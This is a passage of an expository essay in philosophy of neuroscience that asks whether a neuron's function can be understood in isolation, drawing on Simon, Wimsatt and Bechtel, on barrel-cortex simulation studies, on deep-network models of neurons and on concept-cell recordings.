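Brains also differ from buildings in how much a weak connection matters. Heat cannot leave the building, so even a slight flow between rooms eventually evens out their temperatures. But a neuron's activity fades by itself, and a faint signal from elsewhere may die away before it builds up. Weak connections therefore matter most to groups of neurons whose activity fades slowly. Suppose two groups each feed a fraction $a$ of their activity back into themselves and send 0.005 of it to the other, and one group receives an outside input of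 1. If $a = 0.5$, that group settles at 2 when alone and at 2.0002 when connected. If $a = 0.99$, it settles at 100 when alone and at 133 when connected, so the connection supplies a quarter of its response.

Many weak connections can also have a large combined effect. Suppose each of 1,000 neurons excites every other with a strength of only 0.0009. If an experimenter stimulates one neuron, the network changes that neuron's response by less than 1 per cent. If all 1,000 receive the same input, each responds about ten times as strongly as it would alone. An experimenter who tested the neurons one at a time would correctly conclude that the network barely affects a cell's response to its own input, but that conclusion would not extend to a flash of light that drives the whole population. This case closely parallels Simon's second result, since each neuron depends on the others only through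 their total activity, and a modeller could replace 999 separate inputs with one number.

Time matters even when the connections are strong. For the earlier pair with $w = 0.9$, we can assume that each neuron, when alone, covers about 63 per cent of the distance to its new level in 10 milliseconds. Both start silent, and the first then receives a steady input of 1.

| Time after the input begins | First neuron alone | First neuron in the pair |
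|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 10 milliseconds | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 100 milliseconds | 1.00 | 3.42 |
| 500 milliseconds | 1.00 | 5.23 |

For the first few milliseconds the loop makes almost no difference, because the signal has barely had time to go out and come back. An explanation of how the response begins can therefore leave out the second neuron, but an explanation of why it lasts must include it. This independence is cruder than Simon's, in which each room has time to settle before its neighbours matter. Here the loop has already added about a tenth by 10 milliseconds, when the neuron is still far from its final level.

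### Wholes that are only sums

Another way to define domination is to start from the opposite extreme, a whole that is only the sum of its parts. In *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, the philosopher William Wimsatt (2006) gives four conditions for a property of a system to be a mere aggregate of its parts' properties. For a pool of neurons, the property could be the total number of spikes it fires per second.

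1. **Swapping parts.** The property stays the same when someone rearranges the parts or exchanges them for others of the same kind. In a pool with no connections, two similar cells can trade places without affecting the total. In a connected pool, moving a very active cell to a spot where it excites hundreds of others could change the total a great deal.
2. **Adding or removing parts.** The property may change in amount but not in kind. Taking a cell that fires ten times a second out of an unconnected pool lowers the total by ten. Taking one out of a connected pool might turn steady firing into bursts.
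3. **Splitting and regrouping.** The property stays the same if someone divides the system and puts it back together differently. An experimenter can count the spikes of an unconnected pool in two halves and add the counts. The pair with $w = 0.9$ has a total activity of 10 when joined and 1 when separated.
4. **No cooperation or inhibition.** No part affects what another contributes to the property. Any synapse within the pool that alters the total breaks this condition.

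Very little in nature meets all four conditions. Mass is the only true aggregate among the examples that Wimsatt tabulates. Even volume fails, because salt and water can take up less room together than apart. The conditions are still useful because, as Wimsatt (1997) stresses in *Aggregativity*, a system can meet them to different degrees, and can meet them under one way of dividing it into parts but not under another. For example, the pair with $w = 0.1$ has a total activity of 1.11, which is close to the sum of its separated parts. A network of strongly connected clusters might fail the conditions badly when divided into neurons but meet them quite well when divided into clusters.

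A system can also appear to meet the conditions because nobody has tested it over a wide enough range. Wimsatt's example is a chain of amplifiers. Within a certain range, the total amplification of real amplifiers is the product of their separate amplifications, so their order doesn't matter. Outside that range, it can. Suppose one amplifier multiplies its input by 10 but cannot put out more than 50, and another multiplies by 2 but cannot put out more than 200. A signal of 1 comes out as 20 in either order. A signal of 10 comes out as 100 if it goes through the tenfold amplifier first, but as 50 if it goes through the twofold amplifier first.

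Neurons have limits of this sort at both ends, since they stay silent below a threshold and cannot fire arbitrarily fast. We can add a threshold to the second neuron of the pair, so that it responds only to the part of its incoming signal above 2, and keep $w$ at 0.9. When the first neuron receives an outside input of 1, it sends a signal of only 0.9, so the second neuron stays silent and the first settles at 1, as it would alone. When the outside input is 3, the second neuron responds and the first settles at 6.32. The interaction contributes nothing to the first neuron's activity in one case and more than half of it in the other, even though the connections are the same. The starburst cells of the retina may be a natural example, since their mutual inhibition mattered for some visual backgrounds and not for others.

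A system that is not an aggregate can still have parts that can be understood separately. Wimsatt takes from the biologist Richard Levins a distinction between aggregate systems and "composed" ones, such as an engineer's circuit. In a composed system, the arrangement of the parts determines what the whole does, but the parts do not change how one another respond, so Levins thought that studying them in isolation could completely specify their properties. For example, the coil, capacitor and resistor in an electronic oscillator do not oscillate on their own, but an engineer can calculate the oscillator's frequency from their separate properties and the circuit diagram.

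The pair with $w = 0.9$ is a composed system in this sense. The loop supplies 81 per cent of the first neuron's response, but the neuron still follows the rule "add up what arrives", and testing it alone would still reveal that rule. So if "function" means the input-output rule, the "unless" in the isolation claim is misplaced, because interactions can dominate a neuron's behaviour without making its rule harder to find in isolation.

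The rule would be harder to find if one neuron changed how another responds, for instance by releasing a chemical that lowers the other's threshold. Counting the chemical as another input would correct the rule. But an investigator who studied the cell in a dish without knowing about the chemical would have no reason to supply it and would infer the wrong rule. Levins's third category, "evolved" systems, covers cases in which even this correction is difficult. Their subsystems have developed together, and it may be hard to decide what the relevant parts are.

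### Taking a system apart as a research strategy

Biologists usually start studying a system before they know whether its parts can be understood separately. *Discovering Complexity* (Bechtel and Richardson, 1993) describes two strategies for this situation. Decomposition divides what a system does into component tasks, and localization assigns those tasks to particular parts. Both are rules of thumb that can fail, because they rely on the assumption that nature is made of separable parts, which is sometimes false.

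In *Dynamics and Decomposition*, Bechtel (1997) describes how researchers often reach a better account of a system through the failures of simpler ones. They first assign a whole activity to one part, as Paul Broca did in 1861 when he attributed articulate speech to an area at the front of the brain. When that account falls short, they divide the activity among several parts with different tasks, as Carl Wernicke did for language in 1874. At this stage they typically picture signals running one way, from part to part. Later they find feedback and arrive at what Bechtel and Richardson call an integrated system. Biochemistry has followed a similar course. In *Organization and Biological Mechanisms*, Bechtel notes that diagrams of fermentation show a main line of reactions with others off to the side, and that following the side reactions often reveals cycles that link different stages of the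 main line.

The parts of an integrated system have only what Bechtel calls "first-order independence", meaning that one can say what each part does while accepting that the others adjust it. He illustrates this with James Watt's governor for the steam engine. As the engine speeds up, weighted arms on a spinning spindle swing outwards, and a linkage closes the steam valve. The engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens again. No part sets the speed alone, but an engineer can state the job of the arms, the linkage and the valve. Someone reasoning from the task of regulating speed would have guessed different jobs, such as measuring the speed, comparing it with a target and calculating a correction.

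Silberstein and Chemero (2013) argue in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences* that systems neuroscience already contains explanations that violate both decomposition and localization. One reason to doubt these strategies is that when parts interact nonlinearly, what each does depends on what the others are doing, so studying a part alone may reveal little about how it behaves in the system. The pair with a threshold is a counterexample to the general form of this worry, because it is nonlinear and has a loop, yet its behaviour follows from two short rules and two connections.

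In a related criticism, White (2016) argues in *Decomposing complexity* that Bechtel and Richardson overstate the problems that feedback and nonlinearity cause. He thinks near decomposability is the wrong test for the biochemical pathways he studies, because the parts can interact to any degree provided that the causal law governing each one stays the same inside the whole. But he also thinks that these laws are often highly sensitive to context, so taking a pathway apart may often be unjustified. White seems right about what it takes to learn a part's rule, but near decomposability still matters for predicting what a part will do while leaving out the rest of the system.

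The brain's visual system shows that a real case can be hard to judge from a wiring diagram. Bechtel cites a 1991 map of the macaque visual cortex with 32 regions and roughly 300 sets of connections, about a third of all those possible. Most run in both directions. He takes this to be an integrated system rather than an indivisible one, because different regions process colour, shape and movement. But a count of connections doesn't measure their strength, and the pair of neurons has the same diagram at $w = 0.1$ as at $w = 0.9$. The evidence that the regions have different tasks comes from single-cell recordings and brain imaging, which show what each region responds to. A region's responses could still be due to the other regions.

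### Whether an investigator could know in advance

Simon offers a general reason to expect separable parts. He imagines two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 pieces each. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, and if he puts it down unfinished to answer the phone, it falls apart. Hora builds stable units of about ten pieces and joins those into larger units, so she loses only a little work when she is interrupted. Simon calculates that if the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each piece added, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. By this argument, evolution should reach complex forms much faster where stable intermediate forms exist, so most of the complex things we find should have parts within parts.

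This is weak evidence about neurons. An animal's brain grows as a whole rather than being assembled from finished parts, and units that were once stable alone may since have become tightly linked. Even if the argument works, the stable units could be circuits rather than cells. Simon himself remarks that nerve cells, like telephone wires, allow very specific strong interactions over great distances, which makes physical closeness a poorer guide to which parts belong together. He also suspects that we may largely fail to observe or understand complex systems that lack this structure. If so, the long record of successful decompositions partly reflects which systems researchers were able to study.

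A slow response is a more direct warning sign. In the pair with $w = 0.9$, the total activity takes ten times as long to settle as a lone neuron's does. A response that lasts much longer than the cell's own reaction time suggests that signals are circulating between neurons, although a slow process inside the cell could produce the same delay. A better test is to measure the neuron's response to a small extra input twice, once with the network free to react and once with the other neurons' activity held steady. This requires control over the other neurons, which experimenters often lack.

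Wimsatt points out that rules of thumb fail systematically rather than at random, so one can sometimes predict where they will fail. For example, holding a neuron's inputs at their recorded values underestimates its response to a change when the returning signal reinforces the original, and overestimates it when the returning signal opposes the original. The feedback was reinforcing when this method predicted 6.26 instead of 10.53. An investigator who knows only whether the feedback reinforces or opposes can therefore predict the direction of the isolated model's error, but not its size.

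Such a test covers only the conditions that someone has tried. In the pair with a threshold, the second neuron stays silent for every outside input up to about 2.2. A researcher could run a hundred careful experiments below that level and find that the first neuron always behaved as if it were alone, but a prediction based on that finding would be off by a factor of two at an input of 3.

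## A cortical neuron modelled together with its network

These ideas can be tried on a real type of cell, the output neurons of the rat's barrel cortex, which respond quickly to several whiskers. Those responses might come from the cells themselves or from the network that feeds them. In 2024 Bast and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations. Nobody can yet record every input to such a neuron in a living animal along with its output, so they placed simulated neurons in a simulated patch of cortex.

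### Building the neuron and its surroundings

The group recorded the responses of five layer 5 output neurons in anaesthetised rats and traced the neurons' shapes. From these shapes it built seven detailed models, each of which divides the cell into many small compartments and calculates the voltage in every one. An optimisation program adjusted the density of the ion channels, the pores that let current through the membrane, until each model responded to injected current as real neurons of this type do. Quite different densities can produce these responses, so the models varied in their biophysics as well as their shape.

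Up to this point, the method tests each model neuron in isolation. The researchers next added a network. They used an anatomical model of the barrel cortex and thalamus to estimate which cells would connect to a neuron at a given location and where on its dendrites the synapses would lie. They placed each model neuron at 81 positions, 50 micrometres apart, in and around the column of cortex that corresponds to one whisker, the principal whisker. In each trial, they simulated a deflection of the principal whisker or one of the eight around it, and made the other cells fire at the rates recorded from each cell type during the same kind of stimulus. They ran 1,000 trials for each combination of position and whisker, a total of 729,000 per model.

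The simulated neurons' average responses to the nine whiskers had a correlation of 0.76 with the averages from living rats, and the responses varied from cell to cell by a similar amount. Some of this agreement came from fitting the models to the data. The estimated wiring did not guarantee a realistic balance of excitation and inhibition, so the researchers multiplied the strength of whisker-evoked inhibition by a factor between 0.79 and 1.56, depending on the model, chosen to fit the measured response to the principal whisker. The responses to the other eight whiskers are therefore better evidence that the models are right. The adjustment also seems to conflict with the later statement by Meulemeester and colleagues that such models reproduced the whisker responses without any tuning to them.

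### A rule with three ingredients

A detailed model of this kind turns inputs into spikes by numerically solving a large set of equations, which doesn't give a simple description of what the neuron is doing. So Bast and colleagues looked for a much shorter rule that would predict the same spikes. They sorted the active synapses by type (excitatory or inhibitory), distance from the cell body and how recently they had been active, then searched for the weights that best predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given millisecond.

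The result is a weighted count of active synapses, which they call the weighted net input:

$$N(t)=\sum_{\tau,z} n_E(z,t-\tau)\,a_E(\tau)\,b_E(z)\;+\;\sum_{\tau,z} n_I(z,t-\tau)\,a_I(\tau)\,b_I(z)$$

Here $n_E(z,t-\tau)$ is the number of excitatory synapses at distance $z$ from the cell body that were active $\tau$ milliseconds before time $t$. The weight $a_E(\tau)$ depends on timing and $b_E(z)$ on distance. The second sum does the same for inhibitory synapses, whose timing weights are negative. The sums cover the previous 80 milliseconds. Excitation matters most about 4 milliseconds after it arrives, and inhibition after about 9. Synapses more than 500 micrometres from the cell body contribute almost nothing.

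This count made most of its mistakes when the neuron had fired a few milliseconds earlier and was still hard to excite. Subtracting a penalty for a recent spike corrected them. If $s$ is the time since the last spike, $r(s)$ the penalty and $g$ a rising curve read off from the simulations, then

$$P(\text{spike at } t)=g\big(N(t)-r(s)\big)$$

Suppose 20 excitatory synapses near the cell body contribute 1 each, another 30 farther out contribute 0.4 each, and 15 inhibitory synapses contribute $-0.8$ each. The weighted net input is $20+12-12=20$. If the neuron has just fired and the penalty is 15, the total falls to 5 and a second spike is unlikely. Apart from the timing and the penalty, this is close to the rule for an artificial unit.

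The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the rule gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case in which the neuron fired than to a randomly chosen case in which it did not. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. For the first model neuron, the weighted count alone had an AUROC of 0.949, and adding the penalty raised it to 0.990.

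These scores are less impressive than they look, because a neuron is silent most of the time. Suppose it fires in 5 of 1,000 milliseconds, and a rule ranks ten silent milliseconds above all five spikes but ranks everything else correctly. The AUROC is still about 0.99, yet with a threshold low enough to catch all five spikes, the rule would also predict ten that never happened. Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel (2023) encountered this problem with a simulated hippocampal neuron in *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*. A measure of this type could not distinguish two predictors, although other measures showed that one timed the spikes substantially better.

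A stricter test compares the short rule with the detailed model, trial by trial, on whether the neuron fires at all in the 25 milliseconds after the whisker moves. They agreed in 96.7 per cent of trials in the best of the seven models, 85.0 per cent in the worst, and 90.9 per cent on average. The figure of 97 per cent sometimes quoted for this method is therefore the best case. These percentages compare one model with another, so how well the short rule describes a rat also depends on how good the detailed model is.

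When the researchers replaced the distance weights with a simple cut-off at 500 micrometres, the AUROC fell from 0.990 to 0.955, and flattening the timing weights lowered it by about as much. But adding information about which type of cell had sent each signal did not improve the rule's predictions, as one would expect if the isolation claim were true.

The success of a nearly linear count is surprising because the detailed cells contain many nonlinear mechanisms. In simulations of one cell, 18 per cent of trials included a calcium spike, a slow, powerful electrical event in the upper dendrites. The short rule did about as well in those trials as in the others, with 86 per cent agreement compared with 90 per cent. NMDA receptors are also nonlinear. These channels at excitatory synapses pass more current when the surrounding membrane is already excited, so neighbouring inputs can strengthen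 one another. Removing them made the neuron less likely to respond. It also changed the best weights, because the receptors make distant synapses count for more and inputs add up over a longer period. The weights had apparently absorbed much of the receptors' effect. A simple rule can therefore fit well even when nonlinear mechanisms affect the neuron's response.

### The same rule but different responses

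All seven neurons followed much the same rule, despite their different shapes and channels. The weights differed slightly, mostly because the main upward dendrite was thicker in some cells than in others. But the neurons' receptive fields, meaning how likely they were to respond to each whisker, varied widely. Some neurons responded to nearly every whisker and others to only a few, and some were more likely to respond to a neighbouring whisker than to the principal one.

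To find the source of this variety, Bast and colleagues changed one property at a time and compared the resulting receptive fields. Moving a neuron within the network altered its receptive field most, followed by changing its shape and then its biophysics. The biophysics result is based on the fewest comparisons because the seven models were built from five shapes, so at most three pairs could share a shape and differ only in their channels. The ranking also depends on how widely each property varied in the simulations. But the positions all lay in or near a single column, so position had a large effect even without moving a neuron to a distant part of the cortex.

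A neuron's preferences vary with its position because position changes which cells supply its input and in what proportion. When the principal whisker moves, the thalamus provides the first extra drive, followed by certain neurons at the border between layers 5 and 6, whose long horizontal axons reach across the barrel cortex. When a surrounding whisker moves, the thalamus contributes little and these border cells provide most of the extra drive.

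So whether the isolation claim holds depends on what "function" means. The seven neurons shared a simple input-output rule, which a researcher could state without describing any other cell. But nobody could have worked out which whiskers drive one of these neurons (its selectivity) by studying that neuron alone, however thoroughly.

An experiment on living rats supports the part of this account about the border cells. Egger and colleagues (2020), whose work Meulemeester and colleagues review, first simulated removing the border cells' input from one column. An output neuron stopped responding to that column's whisker, but its responses to other whiskers did not change. The group then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into the corresponding columns of real rats and saw the predicted loss. *Traffic lights for perception* (2019), from the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology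 of Behavior, compares the border cells to a traffic light that must turn green before information can leave the cortex. The comparison fits the surrounding whiskers better than the principal one, because in the 2024 simulations, losing the border cells largely abolished responses to surrounding whiskers but only made responses to the principal whisker less likely.

### A neuron that cannot answer back

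The other cells in these simulations fired at recorded rates, so the modelled neuron could not affect its own input. Real output neurons take part in feedback loops. They excite one another, and according to Bast and colleagues they are the main source of the steady input that each receives before a whisker moves. They also send signals to a second region of the thalamus, which sends signals back to the barrel cortex. The recordings come from intact brains, so they already include whatever these loops contributed under the recorded conditions.

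Predicting the effect of a change is riskier. Deleting the border cells' input to a simulated neuron leaves every other input unchanged. In a living brain, silencing the border cells would also alter the activity of the other cells they excite, and those changes might reach the output neuron by other routes. The muscimol experiment is valuable partly because activity in the rest of the real network could change too. The predicted whisker still dropped out of the receptive field, so any indirect effects were evidently too weak to overturn the prediction in that case.

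The short timescale also somewhat reduces the error from using fixed inputs, since the simulations cover only about the first 25 milliseconds and feedback takes time to build up. In the two-neuron example with strong connections, feedback had added only about a tenth to the first neuron's activity after 10 milliseconds. A single output neuron probably has little influence on its own input anyway, but a stimulus that nobody has recorded could drive the whole population in a way that the fixed inputs would not reflect.

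The recordings came from young, anaesthetised rats that did not move their whiskers themselves. Bast and colleagues think such a simple rule will probably not hold in general. Even under these conditions, the rule predicted well whether a neuron would fire but poorly how many spikes it would fire, because it could not account for bursts. Bursts are rapid groups of two or more spikes, and they are more common in awake animals.

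### The same kind of neuron as a deep network

A few years earlier, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) had described the same type of neuron very differently in a preprint of *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*. They started from a detailed simulation of a layer 5 cell from the rat's touch cortex, scattered synapses evenly over its dendrites and activated them at random. Then they trained artificial networks to predict the cell's output, millisecond by millisecond, from the same inputs. A deep network passes signals through several layers of units in turn, and they used the number of layers needed as a rough measure of how complicated the neuron's rule for turning inputs into output is.

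As a check, they first applied the method to a textbook model that adds up its inputs, slowly loses charge and fires at a threshold. A network with one hidden unit between its inputs and output was enough to imitate it. The detailed cell required seven layers of 128 channels each, where a channel is a unit that the network applies again at every moment. The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021) puts the usual size at about 1,000 artificial neurons and reports that Beniaguev had expected three or four layers to be enough.

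The two groups' results are compatible. Beniaguev and colleagues wanted a network that would work for a wide range of inputs, and theirs also did well on inputs far outside its training data. Bast and colleagues deliberately gave up generality to get a readable rule for one situation. Both groups found that NMDA receptors were the main source of the difficulty. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the receptors from their simulated cell, a network with one hidden layer could imitate it. When Bast and colleagues removed them, the AUROC of the short rule rose to 0.99999.

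The seven-layer network had an AUROC of 0.991 and the short rule 0.990, but the two received different inputs, so their similar scores don't show that seven layers were unnecessary. The number of layers is also an imperfect measure of complexity. London told Quanta Magazine that the relation between the two is not obvious, and a network with fewer layers might succeed if each layer were far larger. Kim and colleagues found that a two-layer model of their hippocampal neuron explained 96 per cent of the variation in voltage at the cell body, about as much as deeper models did. It failed mainly on small, sharp jumps in voltage that began as spikes in the dendrites. These jumps were too brief to affect the average much, but they strongly influenced when the neuron fired.

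The work by Beniaguev and colleagues partly supports the isolation claim. They replaced the other cells with random signals and captured the neuron's input-output rule well. They could also interpret some of what their artificial network had learned as dendritic branches matching their input against templates spread over space and time. But the artificial network has about a thousand units, which is a lot to keep in mind as a description of one cell. The short rule found by Bast and colleagues was easier to grasp because they knew roughly which inputs a whisker deflection produces, and that knowledge came from the surrounding network. A researcher can study the rule for every possible input in isolation, but finding the much simpler rule for the inputs a neuron actually receives requires knowing what those inputs are. One of the method's developers has since proposed applying the same strategy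 of narrowing the conditions to language models.

### How one spike becomes three

The missing bursts led the group to re-examine the anatomy. In *Thalamus enables active dendritic coupling of inputs arriving at different cortical layers*, Bast, Guest and colleagues (2025) traced more than 13,000 contacts between axons from the thalamus and ten output neurons. About 60 per cent of the synapses lay near the cell body, but on the main upward dendrite they were densest near its first branch point, where calcium spikes begin. This was true whether the branch point lay in layer 2, 3 or 4, and simple overlap between axons and dendrites could not explain it.

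In recordings from 25 of these neurons, a puff of air on the whiskers usually produced a single spike. Bursts of two spikes made up 8 per cent of the responses, and bursts of three 3 per cent. To look for the cause, the researchers combined 68 model neurons with 9,720 patterns of connections, giving 660,960 versions. About a tenth of these reproduced the recorded firing rates and all three kinds of response. Every cell shape, every set of biophysical parameters and every pattern of connections appeared in at least one successful version.

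The group then removed inputs from the successful versions one source at a time. Without the signals that reach the neuron indirectly, through other cortical cells, it hardly ever fired. Without the direct signals from the thalamus it still fired single spikes, but the bursts disappeared. Disabling the active channels in the upper dendrites abolished bursts of three and spared bursts of two. The simulations suggest that a burst of three arises as follows:

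1. Ongoing activity in the cortex slightly excites the upper dendrites before the whisker moves.
2. The direct signal from the thalamus arrives at the branch point and brings it closer to the threshold for a calcium spike. It is too weak to cross the threshold alone.
3. Signals that have passed through other cortical cells arrive a little later and push the dendrite over the threshold.
4. The calcium spike helps to turn what would have been one or two output spikes into three.

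In the first step, the upper dendrites were on average only 1.4 millivolts more excited before bursts of three than before other responses. But reducing their input during the preceding 20 milliseconds made these bursts rarer.

If this mechanism is right, the same signal from the thalamus should produce different outputs depending on what the cortex was doing beforehand. To test this, the researchers used a virus to make the thalamic axons sensitive to light, so that a flash would deliver nearly the same input every time. Bursts of three were generally absent when cortical activity had not risen above baseline. Small increases in activity mostly added bursts of two, and larger increases also added bursts of three, much as the simulations had predicted. In awake rats that touched a pole with their whiskers, bursts of three were 3.7 times as common as in the anaesthetised rats, while single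 spikes and bursts of two were about equally common in both groups.

The evidence is still indirect. A decisive experiment would block the thalamic signal at the branch point while leaving the neuron's other inputs intact, but nobody can yet do this in a living animal. *How the brain merges sensory input with context*, from the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior, links the mechanism to how experience, expectation and emotion influence perception. That link remains a conjecture, because the light experiment was done in anaesthetised rats and measured only the general level of electrical activity in the cortex.

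The 2025 result is consistent with the input-output sense of the isolation claim, because the signals interact inside one cell. But it shows that a rule that works under one set of conditions can omit something important. If a researcher had sampled only moments of low cortical activity, the neuron would have seemed unable to fire three spikes in response to a signal from the thalamus. Whether it did so depended on its state just before the stimulus, which other neurons had largely set.

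### When many different models agree

Both studies use a form of argument that Meulemeester and colleagues turned into general software in August 2026. A single detailed model that reproduces a recording proves little, because many combinations of parameters can produce the same behaviour, a property biologists call degeneracy. The software therefore builds a large and deliberately varied set of models, keeps those that reproduce the recording, and looks for mechanisms that all the remaining models depend on. The researchers call this agreement "model consensus". For the layer 5 output neurons, they had already generated 4.2 million models from 12 cell shapes, each with 35 adjustable biophysical parameters.

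Consensus among models is a good defence against mistaking an accident of one model for a fact about the brain. In the study of bursts, the surviving models also matched measurements that were not used to select them, such as the size and duration of voltage changes in the upper dendrites of real rats. Consensus protects less well against an assumption that all the models share. In the group's early models, for example, each column of the barrel cortex worked on its own. These models reproduced responses in layers 2 and 4, but they reproduced those of the output neurons in layer 5 only after the researchers measured the long horizontal connections between columns and added them.

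In that case, the shared mistake was detectable because the models failed to match the recordings. A missing feedback loop might not cause such a mismatch. All of the whisker models leave out feedback through the modelled neuron, so their agreement cannot show that this feedback is unimportant. Meulemeester and colleagues acknowledge that their software cannot yet simulate recurrent networks of such detailed neurons. They see no obstacle in principle, but the simulation would require an enormous amount of computation, and they suggest that short rules like the one from 2024 could replace the detailed cells.

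## What a neuron's preferred stimuli show about its role

The simulated whisker cells followed nearly the same input-output rule but preferred different whiskers because they were in different places. A cell's measured selectivity therefore partly reflects what other neurons have already done. Selectivity is also what neuroscientists have measured most often, and for much of the twentieth century many of them treated it as the best available guide to a neuron's function.

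### Measuring a receptive field

To measure selectivity in the visual system, an experimenter places a fine electrode beside a neuron, shows the animal a stimulus, counts the spikes, and repeats this many times. The cell's receptive field is the region of the visual field where stimuli change its firing. The experimenter then varies one property of a stimulus inside that region, such as the angle of a bar. The average spike counts across all the angles form the cell's tuning curve. A cell that averages 2 spikes for a horizontal bar, 8 for a bar at 45 degrees and 20 for a vertical bar is tuned to vertical.

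Even with a perfect tuning curve, it is hard to infer the stimulus from a neuron's response. A count of 8 spikes could come from a bar tilted 45 degrees to the left or right, or from a faint vertical bar.

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel made this method famous in the primary visual cortex (V1), where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. *The life of the cortical column* recounts that they first tried round spots of light and dark, but the cat's cells did not respond. In 1958, after hours of recording from one cell, they inserted a glass slide with a black dot into their projector, and the cell "went off like a machine gun". It was responding to the faint moving line cast by the slide's edge, not to the dot. *Beyond Rehabilitation of Acuity, Ocular Alignment, and Binocularity in Infantile Strabismus* describes their later finding that most V1 neurons respond to bars at a preferred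 angle within a small, roughly rectangular region of the visual field.

These findings seemed to reveal function because they fitted a plausible account of how vision works. If several cells whose round receptive fields lie in a row all excite one V1 cell, that cell will respond to a line. If several of these line cells excite another cell, it can respond to a line anywhere in a wider area. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, notes that in this scheme cells become both more selective and less tied to an exact position at each step. A cell's tuning then looks like a stage in recognising objects. Hubel and Wiesel were cautious, writing in 1965 that the steps they had found went only a short way towards explaining how we perceive everyday shapes. Others included the inference in the definition of a receptive field. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights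 on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, quote a definition of it as the feature that activates a neuron and "defines its function".

### Barlow's five dogmas

The boldest statement of this approach came from Horace Barlow. Barlow (1972), in *Single Units and Sensation*, proposed five dogmas, which he himself called speculative:

1. Understanding nervous function requires looking at interactions between cells, rather than at anything larger or smaller, because behaviour depends on how those interactions are organised.
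2. The sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as it can with as few active neurons as possible.
3. Experience and development match each sensory neuron's trigger feature, the stimulus that sets it off, to patterns that recur in the animal's surroundings.
4. Perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each standing for a pattern of events about as complex as the meaning of a word.
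5. Rapid firing in such a neuron means high certainty that its trigger feature is present.

Barlow's first dogma is about interactions between neurons, so he was not claiming that a neuron can be understood without its neighbours. His fourth and fifth dogmas let us infer a neuron's role from its selectivity. If perceiving a face just is the firing of a few cells, then we can learn what those cells are for by finding out what makes them fire.

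In an imagined conversation that The Information Philosopher reproduces, the vision scientist David Marr agrees with Barlow that nothing else in the brain is looking at what the cells do. But he objects that Barlow leaves out the computational theory, an account of what problem the system is solving. In Cummins's terms, a cell's tuning does not show which capacity the cell contributes to.

Barlow rejected the idea of one cell per percept, though critics often take him to have believed in "grandmother cells", neurons that respond only to one particular person or thing. The name comes from a story that Jerry Lettvin told students at MIT in the late 1960s, in which a surgeon destroys some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a patient's mother, and the patient can no longer think of her. According to Gross, Barlow thought that a percept varies in too many ways for one cell to represent it, and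 proposed a small group of "cardinal" cells instead. The term plays on William James's earlier idea of a single "pontifical" cell attached to consciousness, since cardinals rank below popes and are more numerous.

Gross's laboratory found the first cells in monkeys that responded selectively to faces and hands. Most face cells do not meet the strict definition of a grandmother cell, because even the most selective usually fire somewhat for several faces. They also differ in which aspects of a face they respond to, which suggests that groups of cells identify a face together.

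### Neurons that respond to one celebrity

Some human neurons come closer. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight people with epilepsy whose doctors had implanted electrodes in the medial temporal lobe to find where their seizures began. This region, deep in the side of the brain, includes the hippocampus and is important for memory.

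In a screening session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. The researchers quickly worked out which pictures had made at least one unit respond. (A unit is either one neuron or a few neurons whose spikes the researchers could not separate.) They then showed three to eight different pictures of each subject that had produced a response, presenting every picture six times for one second each time.

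Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and these responded on average to only 2.8 per cent of the pictures. Of the 132, 51 had an invariant response, meaning that they responded to different pictures of the same subject but mostly not to other pictures. The researchers judged this with the AUROC measure that Bast and colleagues used, and counted a unit as invariant only if it separated the pictures of its subject from the rest better than it separated any of 99 randomly chosen sets of pictures.

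One hippocampal neuron, tested with 87 pictures, fired for all seven photographs that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston alone and was nearly silent otherwise. It did not respond to pictures of her with Brad Pitt. A neuron in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, Berry in costume as Catwoman and her written name. The shapes and colours of these images could not explain its responses. Quian Quiroga later called such neurons "concept cells", as Nautilus reports in *Finding the Concept That Is Jennifer Aniston in My Brain*.

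These recordings are good evidence against the idea that every concept is spread thinly across a vast number of neurons. But as Quian Quiroga and colleagues explain, they don't show that one cell stands for one person. Eight of the 51 invariant units responded to two different subjects. *Invariance of Single Cells in Human MTL*, the supplement to the study, describes a neuron that responded to pictures of two landmark buildings, which the patient took to be the same one, and also to Aniston together with Pitt. The sessions lasted about half an hour, so the researchers could test only a tiny fraction of what a patient might recognise.

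The researchers found so many responsive cells so quickly that each cell probably responds to more than one person or thing. Suppose a patient can recognise 10,000 people and things (an invented figure), and each neuron responds to exactly one of them. Ninety-four pictures should then set off about 3 of the 343 single neurons in the study, but 64 responded. For that many to respond, each neuron would have to respond to roughly twenty of the 10,000. The calculation is crude, partly because the researchers chose some pictures after interviewing the patient, but only a very strong bias could explain so large a difference. There must also be many Aniston cells if an electrode can hit one by luck.

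A neuron that responds only to Halle Berry could help the patient recognise her or help turn what the patient sees into lasting memories, and its tuning would look the same in either case. People who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive images normally. Quian Quiroga and colleagues think these cells are more likely to help form memories.

### Information that no single neuron carries

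In a population code, the joint activity of many neurons carries information, whether or not any one neuron carries it clearly. The smallest example needs two neurons. Let $a$ and $b$ be two quantities in the world, and let each neuron's change from its resting rate be

$$r_1 = a + b, \qquad r_2 = a - b$$

If $r_1 = 4$, then $a$ could be 3 and $b$ could be 1, or the other way round, or any other pair that adds up to 4. The second neuron is just as ambiguous. Together they leave no doubt:

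$$\frac{r_1 + r_2}{2} = a, \qquad \frac{r_1 - r_2}{2} = b$$

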